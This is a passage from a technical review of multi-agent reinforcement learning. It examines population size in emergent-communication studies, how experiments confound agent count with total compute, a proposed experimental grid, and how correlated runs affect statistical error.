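| Best of ten separate pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| Population of 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Population of 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 10 pairs, with imitation | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

On faces, a population of ten does better than the average pair but has almost no advantage over the best of ten pairs. On objects, it does worse than the best of ten. The larger population did no better than the population of ten, though the fair comparison for it would be the best of 50 pairs, which is harder to beat. Populations did better when speakers regularly copied the most successful speaker in a random group, although this added training steps.

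However, the pair that was best on clean pictures was less robust to noise. When Chaabouni and colleagues added noise to the pictures, its accuracy on objects fell by 27.8%, compared with 18.9% for the average pair and 14.6% for the population of ten. The best pair had apparently become too specialised.

Michel and colleagues propose an explanation for why larger populations help so little. In the usual method, every listener trains with every speaker, so listeners can learn all the speakers' languages. At the optimum, a population of any size is then solving the same problem as a single pair. The researchers instead join each speaker to one listener as a single agent, and train that listener only on its own speaker's messages. Speakers are still rewarded when others understand them, so they have to move towards a common language. In the ring of 20, this raised accuracy on pictures between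 agents that had never trained together from 5% to 96%. In a separate test with artificial objects, languages became more systematic as populations grew, which hardly happened with the usual method.

Population size can also matter when agents differ. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, found that larger populations of identical learners improved none of their four measures of language quality. When the agents learned at different speeds, going from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each made the languages 22% more systematic on average. But the large populations still did worse than the best small population with a well-chosen ratio of speaker to listener learning speed. A large population may help mainly because it is more likely to include a few fast speakers and slow listeners, which a researcher can choose directly.

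Training very large populations is at least possible. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), success fell only from 99.0% with 10 agents to 95.9% with 1,000. Each agent had 100,000 interactions on average in both cases, so the total rose from 500,000 to 50 million.

The strongest evidence for training many agents comes from *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), which trained agents to communicate with 20-stroke sketches, then tested them with agents from separately trained groups. For handwritten digits, success with these strangers rose from 23% for lone agents to 90% for groups of 256, where guessing would give 10%. For photographs, it rose from 16% to 46% with groups of 64. Larger groups drew sketches that looked more like the pictures, which gave separate groups a shared basis for communicating. Arbitrary symbols don't resemble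 what they represent, so separate groups have no reason to settle on the same ones.

Kim also explains why no simple rule for dividing training is fair. Giving every agent the same number of updates leaves each pair in a larger group with less practice together, while giving every pair the same practice means each agent in a larger group trains far more. Kim instead stopped each group when its members understood one another equally well, at 95% accuracy for digits. Total training grew in proportion to group size, so training per agent stayed roughly constant. Larger groups also did better when Kim stopped at 80% or 99%, so the result doesn't depend on one level of training. But no lone agent received as much training as a whole group of 256.

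### What the studies held fixed

The table lists these experiments with some from earlier sections. The last column shows what else changed in each one and could also explain its result.

| Study | What changed | Held fixed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues, population size | 1 to 16 agents | Steps per agent; one GPU per agent | Total steps, up to 16 times as many |
| Jaderberg and colleagues, Atari | 10 to 80 agents | Steps per agent | Total steps, up to 8 times as many |
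| Wan and colleagues | 8 or 24 agents | Steps per agent | Total steps, 3 times as many |
| AlphaStar | With or without exploiters | Steps per agent, apparently | Total steps |
| TStarBot-X | 4 or 8 exploiters | GPUs and elapsed time | Starting networks and reset rules |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Training algorithm | Total steps; tuning runs | Steps per best response in PSRO |
| ROTATE | How to make partners | Total steps, except for Fictitious Co-Play | Number of partners |
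| PopGen | 1 to 8 distinct partners | Final agent's steps | Nothing in training, since partners are programs |
| ScaPT | How to store partners | Memory | Number of partners |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | One population or ten separate pairs | Total updates | Selection of the best pair |
| Kim | 1 to 256 agents | Accuracy within the group | Total steps, roughly in proportion |

In the studies that changed only the number of trained agents, total training grew with that number. The studies that held total training fixed mostly compared methods that differ in much more than the number of agents. TStarBot-X came closest to testing the trade-off between number and depth, but its exploiters also started differently. PopGen does not address depth.

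### The missing grid

A direct test would vary number and depth separately. For Capture the Flag, it could look like this, with each cell giving the steps per agent:

| Total steps | 1 agent | 4 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | **3 billion** | 750 million | 188 million |
| 12 billion | 12 billion | **3 billion** | 750 million |
| 48 billion | 48 billion | 12 billion | **3 billion** |

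McKee and colleagues ran the three cells in bold, which lie on a diagonal. Moving along the diagonal changes both the number of agents and the total compute. Moving along a row changes only how the compute is divided among agents, so the rows would show whether 16 agents are better than one agent trained 16 times as long. Comparing rows would show whether the best number of agents rises with total compute, as it might if an agent needs a minimum amount of training before it is a useful opponent.

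*Investigating Training Efficiency of Direct Scaling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar unit, the agent-step, to compare training effort across teams of different sizes. It studies team size rather than the number of distinct policies. Training a small team before enlarging it sped up learning when the agents could play similar roles, but helped less when they had to specialise. The best combination of agent count and training length could likewise differ from game to game, so testing a single game wouldn't show which combination is best in general.

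McKee and colleagues rated their Capture the Flag populations only against one another. A better test would use a panel of outside opponents, plus new opponents trained to beat each finished agent, with equal compute for each. When there are 16 agents to choose from, the top scorer is also more likely to have been lucky, so researchers should choose the agent using one set of opponents and report its results against another.

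Each cell also needs its own tuning. A learning-rate schedule that suits a run of 188 million steps would lower the rate far too early in a run of 48 billion. If the researcher tuned only the bold cells, the others would look worse than they are.

At McKee and colleagues' speed of about a billion steps a day on each agent's GPU, the six empty cells would take 126 GPU-days, or 630 with five runs of each. Their own Capture the Flag runs with different population sizes took about 465, so the amount of compute is feasible. Time is a bigger obstacle. Sixteen agents can train side by side in three days, whereas one agent trained for the same total number of steps would need 48 days, unless the researcher can spread its training over more chips. A lab with many processors and a deadline might reasonably choose 16 agents even if one agent trained for longer would be slightly better.

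### Sixteen agents are not sixteen results

Each cell of that grid also needs repeated runs. With a fixed compute budget, larger populations leave room for fewer repeats, which makes the findings less reliable. Agents that train together share a history, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

Suppose the average score varies from one population to the next with a variance of 9, and agents within a population vary around that average with a variance of 3. If a researcher trains k populations of m agents and averages all the scores, the error variance of the result (the expected squared distance from the true average) is

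9/k + 3/(k × m)

With 16 agents in total, the last term is always 3/16, or 0.19. Everything else depends on the number of populations.

| How the 16 agents train | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 1 population of 16 | 9.19 |
| 2 populations of 8 | 4.69 |
| 4 populations of 4 | 2.44 |
| 8 populations of 2 | 1.31 |
| 16 agents, each alone | 0.75 |

With the same number of agents and the same training, eight populations of two give less than a third of the error variance of two populations of eight. Enlarging the two populations would hardly help, since even a thousand agents in each would leave the error variance at 4.5. Using too few populations is also an easy mistake to miss, because a researcher who treated the scores from two populations of eight as 16 independent results would, on average, calculate an error variance of 0.49, about a tenth of the true figure.

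Researchers can't learn how populations of eight behave by training eight populations of two. They have to train several populations of eight, and in this example, training eight agents instead of one reduces the variance of a single run's average only from 12 to 9.4, for eight times the compute. With a fixed budget, every increase in population size therefore leaves fewer repetitions for testing whether the increase helped.

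McKee and colleagues correctly counted each run as one observation. Their Overcooked result shows how much the number of runs matters. With 20 runs, the 103-point gain from one agent to eight was 3.7 times its standard error. With five runs and the same spread, it would have been only 1.8 times, and they would probably have reported no clear effect, as they did for HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation.

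Some of Kim's statistics are easier to misread. The 240 scores for each group size come from pairing 16 groups with one another, so each group affects 30 scores. The rise from 23% to 90% is too large for this dependence to matter. Dependence matters more for the reported link between an agent's success with strangers and how closely its sketches resemble the pictures, because the very small p-values come from counting individual agents, many of which trained together.

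### Runs that score the same and behave differently

A larger population can sometimes reduce the variance between populations. In Rita and colleagues' experiments with mixed learning speeds, going from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each cut the standard deviation between runs to a tenth for how similar the speakers' languages were, and to half for how systematic they were. Part of this is averaging, because a small population can happen to draw mostly fast or mostly slow learners. With identical learners, larger populations were no more consistent. In McKee and colleagues' Overcooked runs, the spread was slightly wider with eight agents than with one. So a researcher can't assume that a large population needs fewer repetitions without running a few to check.

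Runs with similar scores on one test can also differ widely on another. Chaabouni and colleagues trained two pairs whose accuracy on ImageNet differed by only 0.23 percentage points. When they tested them on faces without further training, one pair scored 68% and the other 28%. With only one pair, their conclusion about how well such languages carry over to new pictures would have depended on which pair they happened to train.

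Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in agents that train alone. They did ten training runs on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Standard methods produced policies that earned high rewards but differed greatly from run to run. On a task where a two-legged cheetah has to run, one policy began with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop and then a larger jump.

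Runs became more alike when each agent was made to act more randomly wherever its two internal estimates of an action's value disagreed. This keeps an agent from committing early to a choice that another run might make differently. The difference between runs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell about a hundredfold with little loss of reward, although the agents learned more slowly. With one of the two algorithms tested, the spread in rewards also fell by up to half.

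Nobody has shown that this works when agents learn together, where each agent's early choices also change what the others learn. If it did, researchers could get reliable findings from fewer runs and train larger populations. It could also remove the differences between runs that cooperative training depends on, since Fictitious Co-Play needs its runs to end up with different conventions.
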